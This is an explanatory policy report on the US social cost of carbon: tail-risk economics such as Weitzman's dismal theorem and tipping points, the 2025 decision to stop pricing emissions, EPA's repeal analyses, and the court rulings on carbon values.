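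The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (2015) kept the fourth value when it revised its figures, but the value dropped out of the main estimates after 2017. *Cooking the Books While Cooking the Planet* (Bryner, 2019) describes EPA's analysis of the Affordable Clean Energy rule as offering two alternatives, domestic values at discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. Neither was meant to represent worse-than-expected damage. The circular advises agencies to assume risk neutrality unless they can justify another assumption, which gives some support for leaving such a value out. The fourth value returned with the interim figures of 2021.

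### Risk aversion in the 2023 estimates

EPA replaced the fourth value by building risk aversion into the average. It used the Ramsey formula, which gives a dollar of damage more weight in a poor future than in a rich one.

Suppose people in the future will be either as rich as we are or four times as rich, with equal probability, and ignore pure time preference. At EPA's central η of 1.24, a dollar lost in the rich future counts for about 18 cents. If a ton of CO2 does $100 of harm in either case, that harm is worth about $59 today. An analyst who ignored the uncertainty and used the average income, 2.5 times ours, would get $32.

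The estimate also depends on which future the harm falls in. If the ton does $200 of harm in the poor future and none in the rich one, the average harm is still $100, but it is worth $100 today instead of $59. If all the harm falls in the rich future, the average harm is worth $18 today.

This improves on the 95th percentile because every simulated outcome counts in proportion to its probability and to how much it would hurt people. Its weakness is that η has to represent both how much people dislike risk and how much less a dollar matters to the rich. EPA cites studies suggesting that η would have to be between 2 and 10 to match the evidence on risk, and concludes that its own estimates probably undervalue reducing climate risk. But raising η would also raise the discount rate. With growth of 1.5 percent a year, an η of 4 gives a rate of 6.2 percent, at which most distant damage would count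 for almost nothing. Some economists use more complex formulas that separate the two roles, but EPA did not adopt them because they require further assumptions that researchers have not agreed on.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that unlikely catastrophes could matter more than anything else in the calculation. His argument is known as the dismal theorem.

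It begins with what he called structural uncertainty. Analysts do not know how strongly the climate will respond to emissions, and they have to estimate the range of possible responses from limited evidence. If a quantity follows a bell curve and its spread is known exactly, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If an analyst has to estimate the spread from only four observations, the usual Bayesian calculation puts that chance at about 1 in 270.

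Uncertainty about the spread thus produces a "fat" tail, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. More observations lower the estimated probability of extremes, but the tail stays fat for any finite number of observations.

The last step combines a fat tail with the standard economic account of well-being. If η is 2, economists can write well-being as −1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Cutting consumption to a tenth of today's level then lowers well-being from −1 to −10, a loss of 9, and each further tenfold cut makes the loss about ten times as large. The probabilities below are invented to show how the tail affects the total.

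| Consumption falls to | Loss of well-being | Probability, thin tail | Adds to expected loss | Probability, fat tail | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 1/10,000 | 9,999 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | almost nothing | 1 in 100,000 | 0.10 |

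With the thin tail, the expected loss settles at about 0.1 however many rows we add. With the fat tail, every new row adds another 0.1, so the total has no limit. We can get a finite answer only by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some level. Weitzman claims that we don't currently know enough to set that level.

If the expected loss is infinite, discounting does not make it finite, even though a 7 percent annual rate divides a harm 200 years away by about 750,000. According to the IWG, Weitzman considered Stern's low discount rate "right for the wrong reasons" because he thought the possibility of catastrophe justified urgent action whatever the rate.

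The official estimates never ran into this problem because officials had built limits into them. In 2010 the IWG gave zero probability to a climate sensitivity above 10°C, a constraint it took from the UN climate panel. Averaging a finite number of simulations also produces a finite result, even if the true expected loss is infinite. If the true loss were infinite, the average would never settle on a value and would sometimes jump as analysts added more runs.

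### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty do not meet.

The result in the table depends on specific conditions. If the fat-tail probabilities fell to a twentieth with each row instead of a tenth, the total would settle at about 0.19. If the probabilities stayed the same but η were 1, the value Stern used, each tenfold fall in consumption would reduce well-being by the same additional amount, and the total would again be finite. The IWG cites work by the economists Newbold and Daigneault, who found that the value of avoiding catastrophe can depend heavily on the probabilities assumed for climate sensitivity and on the damage function at high temperatures.

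Nordhaus is right that uncertainty does not generally imply an infinite expected loss. But this does not show that the actual tail is thin, and we cannot determine from records of past climates and economies whether the probability of ruin falls tenfold or twentyfold at each step. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technicalities, and Nordhaus's criticism does not refute the basic idea.

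Robert Pindyck objected to the assumption that losses can be unlimited. If there is a limit to how much well-being society can lose, even a fat-tailed distribution gives a finite estimate. Ordinary behavior supports him to some extent, since people accept small risks of death for higher pay or a shorter journey, which they would not do if they treated death as infinitely bad. In a simplified climate model that the IWG describes, Pindyck used a thin-tailed distribution and found that in most cases the risk of extreme outcomes added only modestly to the value of cutting emissions.

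But the expected loss then depends on the lower bound set for consumption. In the fat-tail columns, it is 0.09 if consumption cannot fall below a tenth of today's level and about 0.39 if it can fall to a ten-thousandth. The amount individuals will pay to avoid small risks of their own death is also an uncertain guide to the loss if everyone dies, because it leaves out the people who would otherwise have been born later.

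Pindyck also replies that climate change is one of several possible catastrophes, along with pandemics and nuclear war. If society would give up 30 percent of its income to prevent any one of five disasters, paying for all five separately would take 150 percent of its income. The theorem helps even less in choosing among them, because it can justify unlimited spending on each. An agency has to compare the disasters, so a value it calculates for one in isolation may be too high.

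The IWG notes an argument by the economists Summers and Zeckhauser that uncertainty may increase the benefit of waiting to learn how much action is needed. The argument is weaker when the damage is irreversible, as with the collapse of an ice sheet.

### What tipping points add

Tipping points are the most concrete way for a climate catastrophe to enter the SCC, and the official figures cover them poorly. EPA's climate model implicitly reflects the warming effects of a few, including the loss of Arctic sea ice and a slowdown of the Atlantic circulation that carries heat north. EPA was unsure whether the model captures thawing permafrost, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest or changes in the Indian monsoon. The model leaves out the release of methane frozen in ocean sediments and the collapse of the ice sheets, although EPA's separate sea-level models simulate the ice sheets.

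Many economists had studied tipping points by assuming some large loss. In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), Dietz, Rising and colleagues reviewed 52 papers and kept the 21 that were based on a physical description of the process. They then rebuilt models from these papers inside a single integrated assessment model and ran it 10,000 times. Including eight tipping points raised the average SCC by 24.5 percent, from $52 to $65.

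| Tipping point | Change in average SCC |
|---|---|
| Methane from ocean sediments | +13.1% |
| Thawing permafrost | +8.4% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | +2.9% |
| Greenland ice sheet | +1.8% |
| Indian summer monsoon | +1.3% |
| Amazon dieback | +0.1% |
| Atlantic circulation slowdown | −1.4% |
| Loss of reflective ice and snow | −1.7% |
| All eight together | +24.5% |

The Atlantic slowdown lowers the SCC because it reduces warming in northwestern Europe. Loss of ice and snow lowers it because standard climate models assume that this process keeps adding warming at a constant rate, when it actually weakens as the ice disappears. The Amazon figure is tiny because the researchers had estimates of the carbon the forest would release, about five years' worth of current emissions, but not of the loss of its wildlife.

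The median increase for all eight was 18.8 percent, and only one run in 200 showed an increase above 132 percent. (EPA cites the study but mistakenly gives 132 percent as the 75th percentile, which makes large increases look far more common than they were. The correct 75th percentile is 22.5 percent.)

Other assumptions produced larger increases. The increase was 58 percent with an η of 2, mostly because of a few very bad runs, and 87 percent if warming permanently slows economic growth. Different scenarios for ocean methane alone added between 4 and 49 percent. When Dietz and colleagues varied all these uncertainties together, the average increase was 43 percent, and the SCC at least doubled in about a tenth of the runs.

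Increases of 24.5 and 43 percent would raise EPA's $190 estimate to about $237 and $271. These figures are rough because EPA's models already partly account for some tipping points. Using EPA's lowest discount rate raises the estimate more than either increase would, to $340.

These results are some evidence against the view that climate tipping points make the SCC enormous, but weaker evidence about true catastrophe. In the model, all eight tipping points together reduce world consumption by about 1.4 percent at 6°C of warming, a loss nobody can check against experience. The researchers also left the most extreme 0.1 percent of runs out of their averages. This is a common way to keep a few runs from dominating the average, but the dismal theorem concerns those runs. In a 2022 reply to a published letter from Keen and co-authors, Dietz and colleagues defended the model as informative but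 described its estimates as a probable lower bound.

### When the tail sets the figure

Better research can still improve the official SCC, because much of it comes from harms that scientists can observe, such as deaths in hot weather. A figure made up mostly of tail risk is harder to improve this way. In the earlier example, a ton has a 1 percent chance of doing $10,000 of harm. Researchers have only one world to observe, but even if they could watch 100 separate worlds and saw no catastrophe in any of them, they could not rule out a true risk of either 0.5 percent or 2 percent. The chance of seeing no catastrophe would be 61 percent at the lower risk and 13 percent at the higher one.

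An administration could therefore set the value at $60 or $210 and defend either with a respectable estimate of the probability. It could also move the figure by changing the largest loss it considers. Expert surveys and physical models can rule out some choices, but they would leave a very wide range when almost all of the harm comes from an unprecedented disaster, such as human extinction caused by AI. An agency should at least publish the probability and maximum loss it assumed, and show how changing each one affects the figure.

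## Declining to put a price on emissions since 2025

Since 2025 the dispute has shifted from which carbon value the government should use to whether it should use one at all. When EPA repealed its climate standards for vehicles, it counted the resulting extra tons of greenhouse gas but left them out of the dollar totals.

### The order and the memorandum

On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, *Unleashing American Energy*. Like his 2017 order, it disbanded the interagency working group (IWG) and withdrew its estimates. The 2017 order had not objected to putting a value on carbon, but the new one condemned the calculation itself for "logical deficiencies, a poor basis in empirical science, politicization" and for lacking a basis in legislation. The order gave EPA 60 days to issue guidance and required it to consider eliminating the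 calculation from all federal permits and rules. Until then, any estimates had to follow the 2003 version of Circular A-4.

The order also argues on economic grounds that using the SCC shifts business to less efficient foreign energy producers and so increases the human impact on the environment. Such leakage reduces a rule's climate benefit, but reverses it only if emissions abroad rise by more than a ton for each ton cut at home. The order offers no evidence of leakage on that scale.

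EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin announced in March that the agency was revisiting the SCC (EPA 2025). Clark, OIRA's acting head, issued the guidance on May 5, about six weeks late, as memorandum M-25-27. He told agencies that the government no longer maintained a uniform estimate, and that they should analyze greenhouse gases only where their governing statutes plainly required it, and then do the minimum. Agencies were also to change any of their own regulations or guidance that made emissions a factor.

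The executive order had asked agencies to report global effects separately from domestic ones. Clark went further and limited the analysis to domestic effects unless the law requires more. Where agencies have to count emissions, he told them not to convert the amounts into dollars, and he expected the cases that call for a dollar analysis to be "few to none."

Declining to price emissions fits poorly with the 2003 circular, which tells agencies to express effects in dollars where they can. The policy is consistent with the circular only if nobody can put a usable value on carbon, and agencies had been using such values since 2008, including throughout the first Trump administration.

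### Low, zero and missing values

Suppose a repeal adds 10 million tons of carbon dioxide to the air. The agency could treat those tons in three ways.

| Treatment | What the agency claims about a ton | Entry in the dollar total |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | It does $7 of harm | −$70 million |
| Zero | It does no net harm | $0 |
| No value | Its harm is too uncertain to price | Blank |

The first Trump administration used a low value for the social cost of carbon. Since 2025, the policy has been to set no value, which gives the same cost-benefit totals as a value of zero. The agency would need evidence to set the value at zero, because that would be a factual claim about the climate, but to set no value it need only claim that the harm is too uncertain. An administration that dislikes an official valuation can therefore remove its effect on the totals without defending a different number.

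Commentators often blur these distinctions. Michael Greenstone, who helped set the Obama-era figure, told Friedman of the New York Times that policies can "assume climate change will have no impacts, but that does not make it so." His comment describes a value of zero, which Clark did not set. Tsai (2026), in *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, makes the opposite mistake by listing climate damage among the items in EPA's analysis of its vehicle repeal. EPA counted the emissions but gave no dollar figure for the damage.

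Clark's reasons would support a low value better than no value. His list of uncertainties begins with whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. Suppose an official thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the IWG's $51 was right, and that otherwise a ton did no harm. The expected cost would still be about $5 a ton.

### From carbon to soot and smog

The new approach appeared in June 2025, when EPA proposed to repeal the Biden administration's carbon limits for power plants. According to *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025), the proposal's impact analysis put no dollar value on climate damage and emphasized the economic benefits of repeal.

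Resources for the Future's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA's Carbon Pollution Standards for Power Plants* estimated that the repeal would cost society $128.9 billion through 2050, counting only health effects and the power sector's finances. If that is right, the repeal fails a cost-benefit test even when carbon emissions are assigned no cost, provided the analyst counts the harm from dirtier air.

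In a routine rule on gas turbines in January 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on that harm too, at least for fine particles and ozone, the main ingredients of soot and smog. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the same language would accompany every proposal from EPA's air office, including the power-plant repeal. EPA presented the change as temporary. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency would keep quantifying emissions while it considered other techniques.

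EPA denied that it was ignoring deaths. "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering," a spokesperson told ABC News (2026). That is true in principle, but EPA promised to keep counting emissions, and a reader can't easily tell from tons of soot how many people will die. The first Trump administration's 2017 analysis of the Clean Power Plan repeal had at least given a range of early deaths.

EPA's main complaint was that its past estimates conveyed "false precision," because it was uncertain how exposure leads to illness, what people would pay to avoid the risk, and which discount rate to use. It also fairly criticized its own shortcut of multiplying tons of pollution by an average health cost per ton, which ignores where the pollution goes. But EPA faulted earlier analyses for giving single numbers "instead of just ranges or only quantifying emissions," so it knew it could have published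 ranges. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replies that the methods EPA now rejects are peer-reviewed and that the agency has relied on them for decades.

Leaving these benefits out does not always change whether a repeal shows a net gain. EPA also repealed its 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants from coal plants. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* gives the agency's 2024 estimates for the limits as $300 million in health benefits, $130 million in climate benefits and $860 million in costs. By these estimates, repeal has a net gain of $430 million if the benefits are counted and $860 million if they are not.

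### The $1.3 trillion saving on vehicles

On February 12, 2026, EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, the formal determination that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and ended the greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks that depended on it. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the savings at over $1.3 trillion from 2027 through 2055, with about $1.1 trillion from cheaper vehicles and $200 billion from chargers and related equipment that people will not have to buy.

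This figure leaves out the rule's costs, which Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, found in a table inside the rule. The table shows more than $1.4 trillion in added costs from fuel, repairs, insurance, congestion and noise. Another $40 billion comes from effects such as weaker energy security and time spent refueling. Subtracting these costs turns the saving into a net loss of about $180 billion.

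EPA also ran three scenarios with assumptions more favorable to repeal. The table gives the net results at a 3 percent discount rate. The last column divides each gain by the extra emissions to show the approximate carbon value that would cancel the gain.

| Oil price | Fuel costs counted | Net result of repeal | Carbon value that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government forecast | Life of the vehicle | −$180 billion | Already a loss |
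| Low, about $47 a barrel | Life of the vehicle | +$250 billion | $30 a ton |
| Government forecast | First 2.5 years | +$790 billion | $95 a ton |
| Low, about $47 a barrel | First 2.5 years | +$920 billion | $111 a ton |

No scenario includes a dollar value for climate damage or for the health effects of soot and smog. However, EPA's final rule in the Federal Register (2026) does estimate that repeal will add greenhouse gases equivalent to 8.3 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide by 2055.

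The old official values would price those tons very differently. At $7 a ton the damage is about $58 billion, too little to change the sign of any scenario. At $51 it is about $420 billion, enough to turn the $250 billion gain into a loss. At $190 it is almost $1.6 trillion, and repeal loses money in every scenario. (These sums ignore timing. Later tons do more harm but discounting reduces their weight, so the two corrections partly cancel.)

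The fuel assumptions matter as much as the missing carbon value. EPA justified its assumption of low oil prices by citing President Trump's policies for cheaper gasoline. When Tsai wrote in April 2026, during a war with Iran, oil was trading at $106 a barrel. One month's price is a poor guide to the average through 2055, but it shows the danger of relying on a favorable forecast.

EPA ignored fuel costs after two and a half years on the grounds that car buyers do not fully value future savings. In Tsai's example, a car that saves $100 of fuel a year for eight years saves about $600 in present value, at a 7 percent discount rate. A shortsighted buyer might pay only $130 extra for it but would still save the whole $600, so shortsightedness is a poor reason to leave out most of the savings. EPA would have a better reason if buyers paid little for efficiency because efficient cars were worse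 in other ways, but then it should count those drawbacks directly.

The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares the repeal with EPA's 2024 analyses of the same standards. In 2024 EPA expected the standards to avoid 8,225 million tons of emissions, almost exactly what it now expects repeal to add. It found a net benefit of about $2.3 trillion from adopting the standards in 2024, but in 2026 it found a net benefit from repealing them in three of four scenarios. The missing climate and health values explain part of this reversal. In 2026 EPA also accounted for the end of tax credits for electric vehicles and assumed that fewer people would accept the vehicles, so the two results are not directly comparable.

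The $180 billion loss supports McDonald's point to FactCheck.org that repeal could cost billions. Independent estimates are larger. In August 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the loss at more than $700 billion over about 25 years. That figure comes from the organization's own modeling and covers only light-duty vehicles, so the gap between it and EPA's $180 billion does not measure any single error.

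Economists writing in *Science* reached a similar conclusion. According to SEJ's *Trump Admin Used Bad Logic To Justify Killing Auto Emission Rules* (2026), they found mistakes in EPA's treatment of fuel savings, technology prices and mileage, and correcting them eliminated the economic benefits of repeal. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026), which probably describes the same work, puts the corrected result at a net loss of $670 billion.

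The $1.3 trillion figure is misleading mainly because it omits drivers' extra costs, most of which EPA had already calculated in dollars. Restoring the carbon value would make the official result worse, but under EPA's standard fuel assumptions, repeal is a net loss even without it.

### Power plants and methane

EPA signed the final repeal of key parts of the power-plant limits on September 14, 2026. *EPA Emissions Repeal* (Jones, 2026) reports the agency's estimate of the savings as roughly $310 billion. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group suing EPA over the repeal, uses a lower figure of $160 billion. Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026), in *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, accuse the agency of hiding "a $2.2 trillion rabbit inside a $160 billion hat." The two savings figures may differ because they use different discount rates or cover different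 parts of the action, since EPA also proposed to repeal its remaining greenhouse gas rules for power plants.

We can't tell from either the $310 billion or the $160 billion figure whether the country gains. Under EPA's January policy, the dollar total excludes the harm from dirtier air as well as the harm from carbon. A later article in the Resources for the Future series estimates that the lost health benefits alone are worth more than twice EPA's savings from the power-plant repeal. For the power-plant and light-duty vehicle repeals together, it finds that the lost climate and health benefits exceed the savings by over $3.4 trillion.

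Health accounts for only about $780 billion of the $3.4 trillion in losses, so more than three-quarters is climate damage. Someone who rejects a high carbon value will therefore reject most of the total. The finding about power plants is harder to dismiss because it does not rely on a carbon value, although it does depend on the health methods that EPA now disputes.

In late October the administration announced that it would also rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*). At $1,600 a ton, the value EPA used when it wrote those limits, a million tons of leaked methane does $1.6 billion of harm. If EPA followed Clark's memo here too, it would leave that harm out of the net result, which would then depend mainly on the industry's savings and the value of the gas it loses.

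The same week, WMAL's *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation* (2026) reported the agency's running total. Two repeals seem to account for nearly all of it, with claimed savings of $1.3 trillion for vehicles and $310 billion for power plants. Farber (2026), in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, calls the claimed savings "a house of cards." That criticism is fair if EPA means the total as a measure of how much better off Americans are, but the total may be roughly right as an estimate of what manufacturers and power companies no longer have to spend.

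### Do uncertain benefits mislead?

Clark argues that a dollar figure for climate harm misleads the public because officials end up "balancing highly uncertain dollar figures against more concrete costs." The history of the SCC supports his argument. In 2024 two federal agencies could properly have valued the same ton at $51 and $190, and the estimates of farm damage from EPA's models differ by a factor of 25. Once an analyst multiplies $190 by 8.3 billion tons, the resulting $1.6 trillion looks as solid as an estimate of what car parts cost, and few readers will check the damage functions behind it.

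Some of the administration's allies make a narrower case. In its comment on the power-plant repeal, the R Street Institute objects that the Biden-era analysis used a carbon value of about $220 a ton, based on a 2 percent discount rate, and says analysts should weigh domestic costs against domestic benefits. These serious objections are reasons to use a lower number. An agency could meet them by publishing a domestic value using a 3 percent discount rate, as EPA did in 2017.

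Clark's argument would also rule out estimates that EPA did publish. His reasons for not pricing carbon include uncertain economic growth, uncertain technology and disagreement about discount rates. All three also affect what cars, batteries and fuel will cost in 2055, and EPA put dollar values on those. According to EESI, an environmental policy group, the agency's estimates of what the vehicle repeal would cost Americans range from $400 billion to $1.4 trillion. EPA dealt with that uncertainty by publishing several scenarios, and it could have done the same for carbon.

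The usual reply to Clark is that a missing value has the same effect as a zero, because the total still includes a rule's costs but omits its climate benefits. EPA's defense is that it can consider an effect without pricing it, as people often do. That is a good defense when officials actually weigh the unpriced effect alongside the total. But the fact sheet that announced the vehicle repeal gives the savings to the nearest $100 billion and no figure for the added emissions, so anyone who relies on it will in practice treat those emissions as harmless.

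In the vehicle rule, EPA came close to saying that the SCC is zero. It wrote that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from all vehicles would have only a "de minimis" effect on public health or welfare, because temperatures would change so little. But the SCC is meant to value small changes that affect many people. Even at $7 a ton, the emissions from this repeal do about $58 billion of harm.

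### Harm known only within a factor of ten

Suppose a rule would avoid 10 million tons of carbon dioxide, and we know only that each ton does between $20 and $200 of harm. The benefit is then between $200 million and $2 billion. The table shows the net benefit for three possible costs of the rule.

| Cost of the rule | Harm of $20 a ton | Harm of $200 a ton | No carbon value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | +$100 million | +$1.9 billion | −$100 million |
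| $600 million | −$400 million | +$1.4 billion | −$600 million |
| $3 billion | −$2.8 billion | −$1 billion | −$3 billion |

If the rule costs $100 million, even the lowest estimate in the range is enough to justify it. Leaving carbon out therefore leads to the wrong decision, and uncertainty about the estimate is not a good reason to do so. If the rule costs $3 billion, even the highest estimate is too low to justify it, so leaving carbon out doesn't change the decision.

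Clark's worry applies to the rule that costs $600 million. An agency that used the ordinary midpoint of the range, $110 a ton, would report a net benefit of $500 million. If it used the geometric midpoint, about $63, it would report about $32 million. Both results look precise, but they differ only because of how the agency chose the middle of the range.

Leaving out the carbon value gives an estimated net loss of $600 million, which is just as falsely precise and lies outside the range of plausible results. The agency would mislead people less by reporting the whole range, from a loss of $400 million to a gain of $1.4 billion, along with the break-even value of $60 a ton. Officials who then rejected the rule would have to argue that a ton probably does less than $60 of harm, or give some other reason.

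## What force the official figure has in agencies and courts

Congress has never set a social cost of carbon (SCC), so the figure's legal force comes mostly from court rulings on whether an agency had good enough reasons for its numbers. In 2006, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) defended a fuel-economy rule by arguing that climate harm was too uncertain to price, and a federal appeals court rejected that argument. Clark repeated it in 2025.

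### How judges review an agency's numbers

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Judges who apply this test check whether the agency examined the relevant data and explained how the facts led to its choice, even if they themselves would have decided differently.

In the fuel-economy case, *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit repeated the Supreme Court's test for arbitrary rules. A rule is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to pass as expert judgment. Judges also cannot uphold a rule for a reason that the agency never gave.

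### The fuel-economy case: "certainly not zero"

NHTSA's 2006 rule covered pickups, minivans and other light trucks for model years 2008 to 2011. To set the 2011 standard, the agency added fuel-saving technology in its analysis until the next improvement would cost as much as it was worth. With this method, leaving out any benefit makes the standard weaker.

NHTSA put dollar values on crashes, noise, congestion, energy security and several air pollutants, but not on carbon dioxide, saying that published estimates varied too widely. Commenters had suggested values from $3 to $26.50 a ton. Several recommended $50 per ton of carbon, or $13.60 per ton of carbon dioxide. A National Academy of Sciences committee had recommended the same value, and NHTSA used that committee's work elsewhere in the rule.

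The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, first ruled in November 2007 and issued a revised opinion in August 2008. The agency's lawyer conceded in court that the range of values began at $3 per ton of carbon, about 80 cents per ton of carbon dioxide, but insisted that NHTSA had assigned carbon no value, rather than a value of zero. "We fail to see the difference," the judges wrote, because the agency's analysis did not account for the benefit anywhere, in numbers or in words. They accepted that the right value was open to dispute but found that it was "certainly not zero."

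The judges also faulted NHTSA for pricing other uncertain benefits but not the benefit of cutting carbon emissions, and for never explaining why the range of carbon values was too wide to use. They rejected its claim that including a carbon value would have made no difference. One commenter estimated that a value of $50 per ton of carbon would have raised the 2011 targets by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon, while NHTSA's standards rose by only 1.5 miles per gallon between 2008 and 2011.

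The court ordered the agency to include a dollar value but did not specify the amount. It also found that the fuel-economy statute neither requires nor forbids setting standards where net benefits are greatest. The ruling therefore applies to an agency that has chosen to decide by adding up costs and benefits, and a low value might still satisfy it. In 2008 the Transportation Department, NHTSA's parent, proposed a rule that used $7.

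Uncertainty can still justify leaving a benefit out. In a 1992 case about a waste incinerator, the same court had accepted EPA's refusal to count the benefits of recycling, because the challengers had "no hard evidence" that recycling would reduce pollution from a plant with modern controls. The judges distinguished the fuel-economy case because its challengers had supplied credible numbers.

### Refrigerators and global benefits

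The next important case concerned whether an agency may use the SCC at all. The Energy Department had used it in 2014 to set efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. The manufacturer Zero Zone and a trade association sued, arguing that the department had no authority to consider environmental benefits and that its carbon values were flawed.

The Seventh Circuit (2016), the appeals court based in Chicago, rejected both arguments. The statute requires efficiency standards to be "economically justified" and lists the national need to save energy as one factor in deciding that. The court had "no doubt" that this allowed the department to count lower carbon emissions.

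The judges were lenient about the quality of the figure. The US Chamber of Commerce had complained that the government had not disclosed who worked on the SCC, that nobody had peer-reviewed the inputs, and that the damage functions were arbitrary. The court considered it enough that the department acknowledged the estimates' limitations and cited supportive letters and the working group's 2010 report, without answering the complaints one by one.

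The challengers also objected that the department had compared global benefits with national costs. The department replied that carbon released in the United States affects the climate everywhere. The court found this reasonable and noted that the challengers had not identified any foreign costs the department should have counted. A weaker objection was that the analysis set 30 years of costs against centuries of benefits. The department explained that it compared the cost of avoiding a ton in a given year with the full value of avoiding that ton, whose harm would last for centuries.

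The ruling lets agencies use a global value but doesn't require them to. It is also a weak test of the SCC, because the standards hardly depended on it. The department expected consumers to gain at least $4.9 billion and manufacturers to bear costs of at most $165 million. Jeffrey Clark, one of the lawyers on the losing side, signed Clark, Byer and Stack's *Reply Brief of Petitioners Zero Zone, Inc* (2015) and, ten years later, the memorandum against pricing emissions.

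### What an agency must say when it changes position

An agency may change its policy, but it has to explain why. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox* (2009) that an agency must give a more detailed justification for a new policy that disregards facts underlying the old one than for a policy on a new subject.

This rule should make some changes to the SCC easier to defend than others. An agency that stops counting foreign damage can present that as a choice about whose losses matter. An agency that says nobody can estimate climate damage has more to explain, because it is contradicting findings that agencies have made since 2008.

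A court applied the rule to a climate value in *California v. Bernhardt*. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages federal land, had issued a regulation in 2016 to make oil and gas companies waste less natural gas, which is mostly methane, and repealed most of it in 2018. The regulation's main benefit was $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion of avoided climate damage over ten years, calculated with the interagency working group's global methane values. BLM cut this estimate to between $66 million and $259 million by switching to the first Trump administration's domestic values.

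Switching from global to domestic methane values turned the rule's net benefit into a net cost. In 2016 BLM expected the rule to cost $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion over ten years and to save gas worth $603 million to $764 million. The rule had a net benefit of at least $740 million under the global values. With the domestic values, even the highest estimates of gas savings and climate benefits total only about $1 billion, less than the lowest cost estimate.

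The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2020) struck down the repeal. The judge wrote that an agency "cannot flip-flop regulations on the whims of each new administration." BLM had justified the new methane value by citing President Trump's 2017 order, which disbanded the working group. She rejected that order as a reason for the repeal because a president cannot override duties that Congress has imposed.

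She also wrote that looking only at domestic effects had been "soundly rejected by economists as improper and unsupported by science" (quoted in Resources' *The Trump Administration's Regulatory Repeal Agenda Faces Another Setback*). This overstates the agreement among economists, since Gayer, Viscusi and the economists who signed the 2016 letter to the National Academies had all defended reporting or using domestic values. Farber (2020), in *Wasting Away in Methaneville*, reads the holding more narrowly. He says the court required BLM only to give some argument for abandoning a global value, which BLM had not done.

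A lawyer for a group that had supported the challengers told Bloomberg Law, in *Court's Ruling Against Trump Elevates Debate on Climate Metric*, that the decision was a warning to other agencies using domestic values. Some other lawyers were more cautious, according to E&E News' *Trump slashed the social cost of carbon. A judge noticed*. They thought much would depend on whether other courts agreed, because a district court's ruling does not bind them.

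The methane value was also only one of several reasons for the decision. The court found that BLM had misread the word "waste" in its statute, had considered no alternative to repeal, and had withheld a key analysis from public comment. The repeal would probably have failed even if BLM had valued methane correctly. NRDC, one of the plaintiffs, reports in *Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Roll Back Methane Rule* that the judge ordered the 2016 rule back into force after 90 days. But a federal court in Wyoming struck down that rule in October 2020, just before it was due to return.

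### The suits against the Biden estimates

Missouri and eleven other states sued over the interim values in March 2021, and Louisiana and nine others did so in April. Both groups challenged President Biden's order and the estimates themselves, without waiting for an agency to use the values in a rule.

In February 2022 a district judge in Louisiana sided with the states and barred the administration from using the working group's estimates, or any estimates that counted global damage or departed from discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The appeals court suspended his order about a month later. A law professor writing in Reason called the judge's opinion "tortured" and noted that no appeals judge voted for a rehearing by the full court. The Supreme Court also declined to intervene.

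In *State of Louisiana v. Biden* (2023), the Fifth Circuit ended the case because the states lacked standing, the legal right to sue. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The states feared job losses and higher prices from future rules, but the judges found that those rules might never be issued. They wrote that President Biden's order "does not require any action from federal agencies" and that agencies were "neither punished nor rewarded" for how they treated the estimates.

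The states had offered two examples of actual harm, and both failed. In one, BLM had calculated the social cost of emissions from an oil and gas lease sale in Utah, but "for informational purposes only," and had not used emissions to decide which parcels to lease.

This reading gives surprisingly little force to an order that said agencies "shall use" the interim values. The judges relied on another phrase in the order, which limited the duty to what was "appropriate and consistent with applicable law." But a year earlier a different panel of the same court had found that blocking the estimates would cause the government irreparable harm, because relying on them was an important early step in agency decisions, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Both views can be right if the estimates shape an agency's early thinking without determining the result.

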